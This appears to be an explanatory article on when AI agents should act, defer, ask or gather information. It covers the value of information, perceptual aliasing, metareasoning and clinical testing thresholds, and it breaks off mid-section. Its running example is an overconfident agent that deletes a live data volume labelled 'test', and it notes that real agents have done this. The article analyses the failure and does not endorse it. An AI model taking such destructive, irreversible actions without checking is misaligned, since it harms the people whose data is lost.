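# When an AI agent should seek new information rather than defer or act

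## The choice between acting, acting cautiously, deferring and looking further

An AI agent is a program that acts on its own to pursue a goal, such as by editing files, placing orders or steering a robot, while people check only some of what it does. Agents regularly lack information they need. For example, a user may ask for a flight to London without giving a budget, or a purchase may depend on a delivery deadline that nobody wrote into the order.

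The agent can act on its best guess, take a milder step that it can reverse later, pass the decision to a human, think for longer, or look for new information. The best choice depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be and on the drawbacks of the alternatives. It also depends on whether any human or machine involved can distinguish the situation from others that look identical.

### What an agent can do instead of guessing

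Acting cautiously means choosing an action whose worst outcome is limited or reversible. Doing nothing usually meets this definition. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, explains that caution depends on reversibility as well as confidence, because slight uncertainty that may be acceptable when the agent can reverse a step may be unacceptable when it can't.

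An agent that defers hands the decision to a human, while an agent that asks gets information from the human and still makes the decision itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and gives the standard rule for deferring, which is that the agent should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the human's expected loss plus the loss from involving the human. Being unsure is therefore not enough reason to defer, because if the human would be just as unsure, the interruption gains nothing. Much the same holds for questions. Only users can say what they want, and no search of the records will settle it, but asking them for facts they may not know wears them out.

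Looking further means obtaining a new observation, for example by reading a log, running a test query or measuring a feature. A feature is any property of the situation that the agent can use in deciding, such as a file's owner. An agent that thinks longer instead works further on data it already has. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from this thinking, minus a penalty for the time and computing used.

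An agent can defer to a person and keep searching or working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that share one human, such as a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for a missing specification or do work that does not depend on it, even while a question is waiting with the manager. If the search succeeds before the manager answers, the agent withdraws the question. The model has separate penalties for delay, each search, interrupting the manager and the manager's time in answering, so a withdrawn question incurs only the interruption penalty. Each failed search makes it more likely that the records never held the specification. In this model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the answer can arrive while it works.

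The right response also depends on what the agent is missing. Suppose a user tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus, without saying which Sarah or how much. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that the agent ask for those details. If an agent cannot confirm whether an earlier step worked, the paper recommends running one limited check and handing over to a human if the check settles nothing. If a step would create a commitment that nobody has approved, the agent should get explicit approval for that specific step, according to the paper. Looking for more information cannot replace that approval, because the agent lacks permission rather than a fact.

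### Situations that look the same

An agent responds to a situation through its representation, the set of distinctions it draws between situations. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (Huang, 2026) models a representation as a map from all possible histories to a smaller set of internal states. The map partitions the histories into cells, one for each internal state, and the agent must follow the same rule for every history in a cell.

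Most merging of this kind is harmless, and no agent could work without it. It does harm only when a cell contains aliased situations, meaning ones that require different actions although the agent represents them identically. Huang measures this harm as the expected loss of the best single action for the whole cell minus the expected loss of choosing the best action for each history separately. The difference is zero exactly when one action is best for every history in the cell that can actually occur. Even a very coarse representation can therefore be adequate, depending on the task and on which situations occur.

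In the simplest case, a cell holds two histories, there are two actions, and each mismatch gives a loss of 1. The expected loss from the cell is then *m* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*), where *m* is the probability of landing in the cell and *p* is the share of one of the two histories within it. When both mistakes are equally bad, as here, an even split is the worst case and a cell that is 95 percent one history is nearly safe. Often, though, one mistake is worse than the other, and such a cell may not be safe.

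Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" and used it more broadly, for any overlap between states of the world and an agent's internal states. One of their examples shows why the broader sense matters during learning. A corridor has eight positions with a reward at the right-hand end, so moving right is always best. The agent's sensors cannot tell the third position from the sixth. Both call for the same move, so they are not aliased in the sense used here. But the agent learns a single value for the pair, which is too high for the position far from the reward and too low for the near one. It then starts stepping back towards the merged position because it rates that move above going on. Even an agent that starts with the best policy abandons it. McCallum's 1996 doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning with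 Selective Perception and Hidden State*, proves by counterexample that the distinctions an agent needs to express the best policy may be too few for it to learn that policy.

### Two ways a distinction goes missing

Sometimes the agent has never made the observation it needs. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forward, but whose decision to back up should depend on whether there is a battery charger behind it. In one of McCallum's examples, a driver watching a traffic light cannot see the car in the side street.

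In other cases the agent received the observation but left it out of its encoding. The driver's eyes also take in the type of clouds and the style of the buildings, and a driver who attended to all of it could not drive. McCallum calls ignoring some of it "creating hidden state on purpose". This selection is necessary, but it can discard information the agent needs. A trained network may do this without anyone having chosen what to discard. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) hypothesizes that if training rewards only the right output, two different states that share a best action may end up with nearly the same internal encoding. This would cause trouble only in a new task or a rare case where the two states need different actions.

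The remedy depends on why the agent is missing the distinction. If it never made the observation, thinking longer about the data it holds cannot recover the distinction, so it has to look, ask or accept not knowing. If the encoding dropped the distinction, the raw data may still be available. An agent that has summarized a long directory listing as "test volume" could reread the listing, which takes some computation but no new observation.

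The two causes can be hard to tell apart. Whitehead and Ballard built a simulated block-stacking robot that perceived the world through only 20 bits, most of which described the two objects it had marked. The bits held little about any other block in the scene, and the missing information could be called either unobserved or dropped. The robot's remedy was to look at the block. Six of its fourteen commands only moved its attention, which let it gather information without touching anything.

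Humans also partition situations into groups they cannot tell apart. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) describes a world with four yes-or-no features and therefore sixteen situations. The human sees two of the features and the machine sees the other two, so each sorts the situations into four groups of four, and each of the human's groups shares exactly one situation with each of the machine's. With a shopping agent, for instance, the buyer knows how urgently she needs the item, and the agent knows how its price compares with the market. In the paper's model, the human decides whether to hand a decision to the machine, and she has to make that choice for a whole group of situations at a time. Similarly, if an agent cannot tell the cases where a human would do better from the cases where she would not, it must defer to her in all of them, defer in none, or pick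 at random.

### The volume labelled "test"

Suppose an agent is freeing disk space and finds a storage volume labelled "test". With probability 0.95 the volume is a test copy that nobody needs, and with probability 0.05 it is live data with a misleading label, which real agents have deleted in similar situations. Deleting a test copy has a value of 10, deleting live data has a value of −1,000, and leaving the volume alone has a value of 0. The agent sees only the label, so the two cases are aliased.

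Deleting at once pays 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −40.5 on average. Between deleting and leaving, the agent should leave the volume alone. To see whether it should first find out more, it needs the value of information: the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the classic formula from decision theory to agents that must either question a user or commit to an action. For an observation *q* with possible results *y*, actions *a* and payoff *U*, it is

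VoI(*q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y*) · max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U*(*a*) | *y*] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U*(*a*)]

The sum is the average payoff, over the possible results, of taking the best action for each result. The term after the minus sign is the payoff of the best action available now. The observation is worth making if the difference between the two is greater than its cost.

A perfect check lets the agent delete in the 95 percent of cases where that is right and hold back in the rest. It is worth 9.5 − 0 = 9.5, and Huang's method gives the same figure for the loss from the aliasing. If checking reduces the payoff by 1, the agent nets 8.5. The table lists each plan separately. In every plan that involves gathering information, the agent leaves the volume alone if the evidence points to live data.

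| Plan | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 | −40.5 |
| Leave it alone | | 0 |
| Perfect check, costing 1 | 0.95 × 10 − 1 | 8.5 |
| Human who knows, costing 4 | 0.95 × 10 − 4 | 5.5 |
| Back up for 2, then delete; a live outage costs 50 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 − 2 | 5.0 |
| Check that is right 90% of the time, costing 1 | 0.855 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 − 1 | 2.55 |

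The imperfect check is less useful than its accuracy suggests. It correctly clears 85.5 percent of volumes for deletion, but half a percent of the time it clears live data. Those mistakes reduce the average payoff by 5, which is more than half of what the correct deletions add.

If the human knows the answer, it makes no difference here whether the agent asks or defers. It would matter if the human also knew something the question did not cover, such as an audit that needs the volume next week. A human who takes over the decision can account for the audit, while one who only answers the question may say "test copy" and never mention it.

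Backing up is different because the agent learns nothing from it. The agent still deletes live data in one case in twenty, but the mistake is less harmful because somebody can restore the data after an outage.

The option of making a backup raises the best the agent can do without looking from 0 to 5.0, so the value of the perfect check falls from 9.5 to 4.5. The agent can also combine the backup with the unreliable check. If it runs the check, then backs up and deletes only when the result is "test", it nets 5.58, which is more than it gets from either the check or the backup alone.

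### When nobody can see the difference

The figures for checking and asking assume that a check or the human can tell live volumes from test copies. If no available check can, and the human sees only the label the agent sees, she has the same odds as the agent. Consulting her and then leaving the volume alone is worth −4, and consulting her and then backing up is worth 1. Backing up straight away is still worth 5.0 and is now the best plan, because it works without anyone knowing which kind of volume it is.

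In the next case, the perfect check and the knowledgeable human are available again, and only the agent's belief changes. It does not know that live volumes can carry this label, so it is certain the volume is a test copy. It calculates that deleting gains 10. It expects the check to return "test", after which it would delete anyway, so it values checking at 10 − 10 = 0, or −1 after the penalty of 1 for checking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general principle that an answer that changes no belief, no authorization and no later action value cannot have positive information value. The agent also sees the backup as a waste of 2 and the human as a waste of 4, so it ranks deleting at once first. Deleting at once is actually the worst of the plans, with a true average of −40.5.

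This case is hard because an agent with no doubt has no uncertainty to act on. Very little doubt would be enough to make it check. If it put the chance that the data was live at only 0.2 percent, it would compute a value of 7.98 for deleting at once and 8.98 for checking first. Lin and colleagues describe the same failure in agents that misread a screen: once the error is in the record, a well-calibrated estimate of the later reasoning can still be confidently wrong about a premise the agent never questioned. Longer thinking helps only if it leads the agent to wonder whether labels can mislead.

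The agent also cannot easily discover that its representation is too coarse. Huang's analysis of how an agent might certify its own representation starts from a known list of candidate environments, only some of which the representation is adequate for. If the list has one candidate, the agent has nothing to test and can compute directly whether its representation is adequate. The disk agent has one candidate, a world where every volume labelled "test" is a test copy, and its representation is adequate in that world.

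A correction must therefore come from outside the agent's own estimate of what it might be missing. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's approach, whether the agent pauses depends on what the operation requires, however confident the model is. If a rule required a backup before every deletion, the disk agent would average 5.0, although by its own calculation it would give up 2 each time.

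## What information and computation are worth before a decision

In the disk example, the value of checking was never negative before the agent accounted for the resources the check used. The same holds for a very wide class of decisions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected payoff cannot expect to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses.

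Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. One estimate of the horse's chances uses only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, while another uses many further facts. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the second, since both are correct relative to their evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson. One of Hosiasson's examples is close to aliasing. A card drawn from a full pack and lying face down is a court card (a jack, queen or king) with probability 3/13. But its back may carry a mark, and perhaps only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. A player who has not noticed the mark gives marked and unmarked cards the same odds of being court cards.

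### Why free information cannot hurt, and when it can

Before the agent sees the result *y* of an observation, its expected payoff from an action is an average over the possible results. An agent that chooses now must take the one action with the best average:

max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y*) · E[*U*(*a*) | *y*]

An agent that looks first can take the best action for each result:

Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y*) · max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U*(*a*) | *y*]

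For each possible result, the best action given that result has at least as high an expected utility as the action the agent would have taken without looking. The expected utility of looking first is therefore at least as high as that of acting without looking, which completes the proof. Schwarz gives the proof in this short form in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The value of information is the difference between these two expected utilities, and it is zero exactly when one action is best whatever the result.

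The proof relies on several conditions:

- The observation costs nothing, including in time and side effects.
- The agent is free to ignore the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can have negative value for a decision maker who judges each option by its lowest plausible expected payoff and has to act on the signal. An ordinary expected-payoff calculation can go the same way. If the disk agent had to delete every volume that passed a check with 80 percent accuracy, it would average −2.4, when leaving every volume alone pays 0.
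- Looking does not change what the actions are worth. Schwarz's counterexample is a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but who can first find out who the villain is.
- The facts do not depend on what the agent does, including whether it looks. In another of Schwarz's cases, a predictor has filled two boxes according to whether she expected the player to look out of the window. The weather has no bearing on the prize, but looking changes the player's beliefs about the boxes and leads to a worse choice. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, also cite a 1971 result by Jack Hirshleifer, who showed that other people's responses to someone acquiring information can leave everyone worse off.
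- When the result arrives, the agent will update its probabilities correctly and then maximize the same payoff as before.
- The agent's beliefs form a single, proper, countably additive probability distribution. Agents with imprecise beliefs may have reason to turn free evidence down, as *Can free evidence be bad?* argues.

Schwarz considers the usual statement of the theorem false, partly because the proof leaves out that anyone who learns a fact also learns that they now know it. That objection hardly matters for an agent reading a file's metadata. A test query that slows down a live database is a more realistic problem, because the observation has a side effect.

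More seriously, the theorem covers only the payoff the agent expects by its own probabilities. If the disk agent is certain of the label, looking would not lower that expected payoff, but it would not raise it either, so the agent has no reason to look.

### What to pay for an observation

Most observations cost something. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard developed a theory of how much a decision maker should pay for information. Sezener (2018) builds on it in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* to value computation as well. The simplest case in Howard's theory is the value of perfect information, also called the value of clairvoyance. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) defines it as the most a decision maker would pay to observe a variable with certainty. In the book's example, Mr. Holmes suspects a burglary and should offer Watson no more than this amount to go to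 the house and look.

For the disk volume, checking whether the data is live can be worth at most 9.5, so the agent can reject any check that costs more without assessing its accuracy. Subtracting the price from the payoff, as in this example, is exact only if the decision maker's attitude to risk does not change with their wealth, but the error is small when the price is small.

The value of an imperfect observation depends on the decision as well as on the observation's accuracy. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through a case with two equally likely states, where the agent earns 1 for matching its action to the state and 0 otherwise. A signal that is right with probability *q* ≥ 1/2 is worth *q* − 1/2, so any accuracy above chance has some value in this symmetrical case.

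A wrong deletion loses the disk agent a hundred times what a right one gains, so deleting is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the volume is a test copy is above about 99 percent. Suppose a check is right 80 percent of the time for both kinds of volume. A "test" result raises that probability from 95 to 98.7 percent, which is still too low to justify deleting. The agent would leave the volume alone after either result, so the check is worth nothing to the agent even though it provides information.

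One observation can be at least as useful as another for every decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment more informative than another if, whatever actions are available, a decision maker can achieve with the first every pattern of expected losses that is achievable with the second. He showed that the first experiment is more informative whenever someone who has its result could imitate the second by adding random noise, without knowing the truth. He also proved the converse for a choice between two hypotheses, which is what an agent with two aliased cases faces. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the equivalence to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

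Many pairs of observations cannot be ranked this way. For example, suppose there are two free checks on the disk volume. The strict check never clears live data for deletion, but it clears only half of the test copies. The lenient check clears every test copy, but also half of the live volumes. The table gives the agent's best average payoff for two sizes of loss, when its only options are to delete the volume or leave it alone.

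| Check | Deleting live data loses 1,000 | Deleting live data loses 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.5 |
| Strict | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Lenient | 0 | 7.0 |

Someone who builds an agent cannot, then, choose the best check without knowing how bad each mistake is.

Some observations rank below all others because their results have the same distribution in both aliased cases. Suppose live volumes and test copies use the same file systems in the same proportions, and the agent looks up which file system this volume uses. Bayes' rule gives

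P(live | *y*) = P(*y* | live) · P(live) / P(*y*)

and since P(*y* | live) equals P(*y*), the probability of live data stays at 0.05 whatever the result. Deleting still averages −40.5, the agent still leaves the volume alone, and the look-up was worth nothing for telling the two cases apart. Repeating it does not help either.

Two observations can be useful together even when neither is useful alone. Suppose the owner and creator of a live volume are always the same person, and those of a test copy never are. Either name alone may reveal nothing about whether a volume is live or a test copy, but comparing the two settles it. An agent that discards every feature with no value of its own would miss this.

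### What further thinking is worth

Thinking, like looking, can be worthwhile because it may change what the agent does. A chess player who keeps analyzing a position and then makes the move she had already chosen has wasted clock time. Good later coined "type II rationality" for rationality that takes into account the time and effort of deciding (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021, *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*). According to *Selecting Computations* (2012), James Matheson observed in 1968 that choosing what to think about is itself a decision problem, and he applied Howard's theory to it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in the late 1980s with an explicit model of what each computation might reveal.

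For a single computation *c*, the value of computation is

VOC(*c*) = E[payoff of the best action after *c*] − payoff of the best action now − cost(*c*)

where all the payoffs are the agent's own estimates. Suppose plan A is worth 5, and plan B is worth either 2 or 7 with equal odds. B averages 4.5, so an agent that acts now picks A. A computation costing 0.4 would reveal which value B has. Half the time the answer is 7 and the agent switches to B, and half the time it is 2 and the agent stays with A. The average payoff is then 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6. Thinking adds 1 and costs 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6.

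If B could be worth at most 4.9, the agent would choose A whatever it found out, and the computation would be worth −0.4. This is true even if B's value could be anywhere from −100 to 4.9, so an agent that thinks longer whenever it is very uncertain would waste effort here.

Usually an agent can think for more than one step, and each step affects which further steps are worthwhile. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard model, a metalevel Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states of the world, physical actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. In the metalevel version, the states are the agent's beliefs, and the actions are computations plus one action that stops the thinking. Each computation changes the beliefs and subtracts from the reward. When the agent stops,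 it receives the expected reward of the best physical action given its current beliefs.

Under Russell and Wefald's full definition, which applies here, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the utility lost in running the whole sequence. The agent should stop computing when no computation has a positive value.

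### Why agents approximate, and where they stop too early

Solving this model exactly usually takes more computation than an agent can spare. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers agents such as a Mars rover that must plan while a sandstorm approaches. Its main theorem shows that deciding optimally when to plan is at most polynomially harder than running the planner itself. This is still harder than the original problem, so the agent must also decide how to divide its time between planning and deciding whether to plan, which leads to an infinite regress. The construction in the proof may also require running the planner to completion, which would leave no planning time to save. The agent would also need to know in advance how the planner's results will develop.

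Practical systems tend to value each computation as if it were the last before acting. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, and they show that it does not hold in general. Even so, their Othello program, which relied on it, soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined far fewer positions.

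Assuming that the agent will act after one more computation is safe when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. The assumption makes an agent stop too early when one more computation would not change its decision but two would. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and has time for only a few simulations. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado then hits does so much harm that one reassuring simulation is not enough to justify leaving people there, though two or more might be.

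One 80 percent check on the disk volume is worth nothing, as calculated above, so an agent that looks only one step ahead skips it and gets 0. Suppose the agent instead plans to run up to two such checks with independent errors, and to delete only if both return "test". Both would return "test" 64 percent of the time for a test copy and 4 percent of the time for live data. Before subtracting 1 for each check, the average payoff is 0.95 × 0.64 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.04 × 1,000, or 4.08. The agent needs the second check only when the first returns "test", which happens 77 percent of the time, so checking reduces the payoff by 1.77 on average, leaving 2.31.

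Callaway and colleagues measured the loss in a simpler task. A program had to predict one of two outcomes, gaining one point if right and losing one if wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, each for a deduction from its score. Their alternative to the one-step rule relies on the fact that, if further computation never makes decisions worse on average, the benefit of thinking must lie between the benefit of one more step and that of perfect information. The program estimates this benefit as a weighted average of the two and learns the weights from practice. Where the best strategy involved gathering more than one piece of evidence, the learned rule scored 7 to 36 percent higher than the one-step rule. It never fell more than about 5 percent short of the optimum.

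### A trial with language models

Language models do much of their reasoning by writing out intermediate steps, so longer reasoning takes more computing time. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) trained two small models from Meta's Llama family to reason at length only when it helped. The reward for a piece of reasoning was how much it increased the log-probability that the model gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) written. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each training question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above the average for that question.

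They compared the result with ordinary prompting and with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning of any length that reached the right answer. The averages cover questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Prompting with worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
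| | Reward for value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Prompting with worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Reward for value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

The gains in accuracy over STaR are within the margins of error, but the 23 and 32 percent reductions in length exceed them. The smaller model also wrote up to 50 percent less on questions it could answer without reasoning than on harder ones, so it had learned to adjust length to difficulty as well as to write less. However, it did not calculate the value of thinking about each new question. Computing the training reward required the correct answer, so after training the model relied on learned habits. The model also could not look anything up, so the experiment did not test whether it could distinguish questions that need more thought from those that need more information.

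Both models are now several generations old. Later large reasoning models learned to reason at much greater length because their developers rewarded correct outcomes. In a later version of the paper, De Sabbata and colleagues observe that the methods for controlling this length often raised or lowered it for every question alike, or left the user to set a budget in advance.

### What thinking cannot recover

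When an agent thinks, it transforms data it already holds, sometimes using random numbers. If that data has the same distribution in two aliased cases, so does anything the agent can compute from it. In Blackwell's terms, the output is at best as informative as the input. If an agent has seen only the label "test", an hour of reasoning about this particular volume will not help it tell whether the volume is live.

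An agent that summarized a directory listing as "test volume" can still learn from rereading it, because the listing may show files written that morning, a strong sign of live data. Good made a related point in defending his theorem. He compared evidence one already has to a record, and argued that consulting a record is itself an observation, worth making as long as it is practically free. If rereading cost the disk agent 0.1 and identified live data perfectly, its net value would be 9.4, compared with 8.5 for the external check. Once the listing is gone from both the agent's memory and the disk, the agent cannot recover it by thinking.

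*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a decision maker who can observe one variable but whose loss also depends on another. Using the observed variable and predicting the hidden one from it reduces the expected loss. Learning the hidden variable through communication can reduce the loss further, by an amount that better prediction cannot achieve.

Thinking can still help an agent that never observed the distinction by correcting its odds. It might recall that people often leave old labels on volumes after putting them to a new use. This doesn't tell it which volumes are live, but it can give it a reason to check. If the agent's probability of live data rises from 0 to 0.05, it no longer deletes at once, and its true average payoff rises from −40.5 to at least 0.

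Metareasoning theory commonly represents a computation as a source of noisy evidence, just like an observation, which makes this difference easy to miss. In the tornado example, each simulation counts as evidence about the damage to a city. But if the simulator starts from the wrong wind speed, running it a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of the damage at that speed rather than at the real one. A designer who wants an agent to weigh computation against observation has to specify in the agent's model which facts each computation could depend on.

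### When the missing case is not on the agent's list

All the calculations so far sum over a state space, the set of possible states of the world to which the agent assigns probabilities. A case missing from that set contributes nothing to any sum. Economists and philosophers call this kind of omission unawareness. They distinguish it from assigning a case a low probability, because an agent cannot assign any probability to a case it has not thought of.

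Ordinary Bayesian updating only redistributes probability among the cases already on an agent's list, so it cannot give any to a newly discovered case. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the relative probabilities of the old cases stay the same when a new one appears. Suppose the disk agent gives 90 percent to "old test copy" and 10 percent to "recent test copy", and then realizes that live data can also carry the label. If it gives the new case 5 percent, the rule sets the others to 85.5 and 9.5 percent, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. But the rule does not determine the 5 percent, and the disk agent's decision depends on that figure.

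The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, a filmgoer wonders whether a film will be in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the difficulty of the language matters too. She thinks easy language is more likely at this cinema and associates it with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. The new distinction has changed the odds between two possibilities she had already considered. Similarly, the disk agent might find "recent test copy" more likely after realizing that a migration tool had been mislabelling volumes recently.

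A defender of the rule can reply that a new case has appeared at the same time as an ordinary update on what the agent knows about it, and that only the update changes the ratio. This saves the rule but makes it less useful, because in practice an agent would have to separate the two steps, and new ideas rarely arrive without some evidence. London and Mohseni accept a weaker requirement in their own model, which they credit to Steele and Stefánsson. Under this principle, an agent's present confidence should equal the confidence it expects to have after its awareness grows, so the ratios can move as long as the agent could not have predicted the direction.

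In later work, Karni and Vierø considered agents that suspect their list is incomplete. Such an agent can add a catch-all case, "something I have not thought of", and give it a probability and a payoff. Even a small probability can have a large effect. If the disk agent gives this case a 1 percent probability and assumes that deleting would then lose 1,000, the expected payoff of deleting is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the agent leaves the volume alone.

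However, the same catch-all applies to every other volume, so an agent using it this way would never delete anything without further evidence. The agent also cannot easily calculate which check to run, because the value-of-information formula needs the probability of each result in each case, and the agent has no description of the unknown case to estimate them from. The catch-all is still a reason for general caution, such as making a backup.

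The economist John Quiggin has asked whether becoming aware of a possibility has a value of its own, comparable to the value of information. The disk example suggests a way to measure it. If the only options are to delete the volume or leave it alone, the unaware agent deletes it and averages −40.5 under the true probabilities, while an agent aware that the data might be live leaves it alone and gets 0. Awareness is therefore worth 40.5, and a perfect, free check would then add 9.5. Most of the benefit comes before the agent has learned anything about this particular volume. But the unaware agent could not do this calculation, because it uses the true probability of live data and so requires the complete list of possibilities. A developer who has read reports of earlier deletions could do it.

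London and Mohseni show that an agent can sometimes value a distinction before knowing what it will be. Their example is an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. At first, each sees only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they find that "dividing" covers several arrangements. In one, the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind, which both prefer to an ordinary split.

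The model assumes that the value an agent currently assigns to an option equals the value it expects to assign after closer thought. A simple version of the argument then resembles Good's proof. If the option turns out to have two versions of unequal value, the better one is worth more than their average, and the agent can choose it. So before reflecting, the agent can expect to gain from any such distinction it might find.

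This works because the agent controls which version of its own action it takes. The disk agent might discover that "delete" covers both "delete with a backup" and "delete for good". But it cannot choose whether the volume is live, so splitting "test volume" into two kinds does not bring the same guaranteed gain. The theorem also applies only if the agent thinks the versions of an option might differ in value. An agent that is sure it already understands its options fails that condition and expects to gain nothing from reflecting.

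## Thresholds for testing, searching, asking and acting

An agent that relies on the value-of-information formula has to recalculate it whenever its probabilities change. Doctors face the same problem with every new patient, and medicine has a shortcut for it. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treating is better than not treating. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added a diagnostic test to the choice, which turns the single threshold into two. If the probability of disease is below the "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. If it is between the two, the doctor should run the test and base treatment on the result.

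### When a test is worth running

UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a medical textbook chapter, derives both thresholds from the losses that a doctor can expect. *B* is the loss from failing to treat someone who has the disease, *C* is the loss from treating someone who does not, and *T* is the cost of the test, including any pain or risk. The test flags a share *s* of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and clears a share *r* of the people without it (its specificity). If the probability of disease is *P*, the expected losses are:

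- *PB* for withholding treatment
- (1 − *P*)*C* for treating at once
- *P*(1 − *s*)*B* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *r*)*C* + *T* for testing and following the result

At the testing threshold, withholding treatment and testing have the same expected loss. Solving for *P* gives

testing threshold = [(1 − *r*)*C* + *T*] / [*sB* + (1 − *r*)*C*]

At the test-treatment threshold, treating at once and testing have the same expected loss, so

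test-treatment threshold = [*rC* − *T*] / [(1 − *s*)*B* + *rC*]

The chapter's example is a drug that shortens influenza by about a day. The drug costs $60 and avoiding a day of illness is worth $160, so *C* is 60 and *B* is 100. With no test available, the doctor should treat when the probability of influenza is above 60/160, or 37.5 percent. The table gives the range of probabilities in which a bedside test is worth using. Its first three rows come from the chapter, and the last two apply the same formulas to a more expensive test and a less accurate one.

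| Sensitivity and specificity | Cost of the test | Test if the probability of influenza is between |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | $10 | 10% and 83% |
| 75% and 95% | free | 4% and 70% |
| 75% and 95% | $10 | 17% and 57% |
| 75% and 95% | $20 | 29% and 45% |
| 60% and 80% | $10 | 31% and 43% |

If the test with 75 percent sensitivity cost more than $26.25, the range would disappear and the doctor should never use it.

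UCSF suggests working out why a test is not worth running by asking whether one would run it if it were perfectly accurate, and whether one would run it if it were free. Doctors do not perform lumbar punctures on healthy-looking babies with a fever, and would not do so even if the test were perfectly accurate, because so few babies would test positive. Screening 30-year-olds for breast cancer with mammograms would be a bad idea even if it were free, because false alarms would vastly outnumber the cancers found.

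A doctor can also go wrong by waiting for a test result when disease is very likely. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* discusses patients so likely to have tuberculosis that treatment would be the better choice even after a negative Xpert result. The doctor should treat these patients straight away.

The formulas also apply to the disk agent, with leaving the volume alone in place of treatment. Suppose failing to protect live data loses 1,000, needlessly keeping a test copy loses 10, and running a check loses 1. A perfect check is then worthwhile when the probability that the volume holds live data is between 0.1 and 90 percent. The range narrows to 0.2 to 7.3 percent for a check that is right 90 percent of the time, and to 0.4 to 3.4 percent for one that is right 80 percent of the time. At a probability of 5 percent, the agent should run either the perfect check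 or the 90 percent one, but not a single 80 percent check.

However, the doctor or agent has to supply *P*. An agent that is certain the label is right sets the probability of live data at zero. This is below every testing threshold, so the agent deletes the volume without checking.

Doctors do not follow the model closely. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, object that it rests on expected utility theory, which people routinely violate. They add a term for anticipated regret, and in their model a doctor guided by regret alone would never order a test, because such a doctor ignores probabilities. UCSF presents the algebra to build understanding, not for use at the bedside, because it is usually hard to express a missed illness, a needless treatment and an uncomfortable test in the same units. A software agent can easily do the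 arithmetic, but somebody still has to choose the units for comparing these harms.

### Searching before asking

The medical model has one test, which the doctor can run straight away. An agent that lacks a specification can search for it repeatedly, or ask someone who may be busy. Wang and colleagues derive thresholds for this case. In their running example, an agent making a purchase needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which earlier orders may contain.

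In each period, the agent can make one search, do one unit of work that does not depend on the missing fact, or wait. The manager is available in each period with probability *a* and, when available, can answer one question. The penalty is *w* for each period of delay, *c* for each search, *κ* for each question submitted and *η* for each answer. The task ends when the agent has finished the other work and knows the delivery time.

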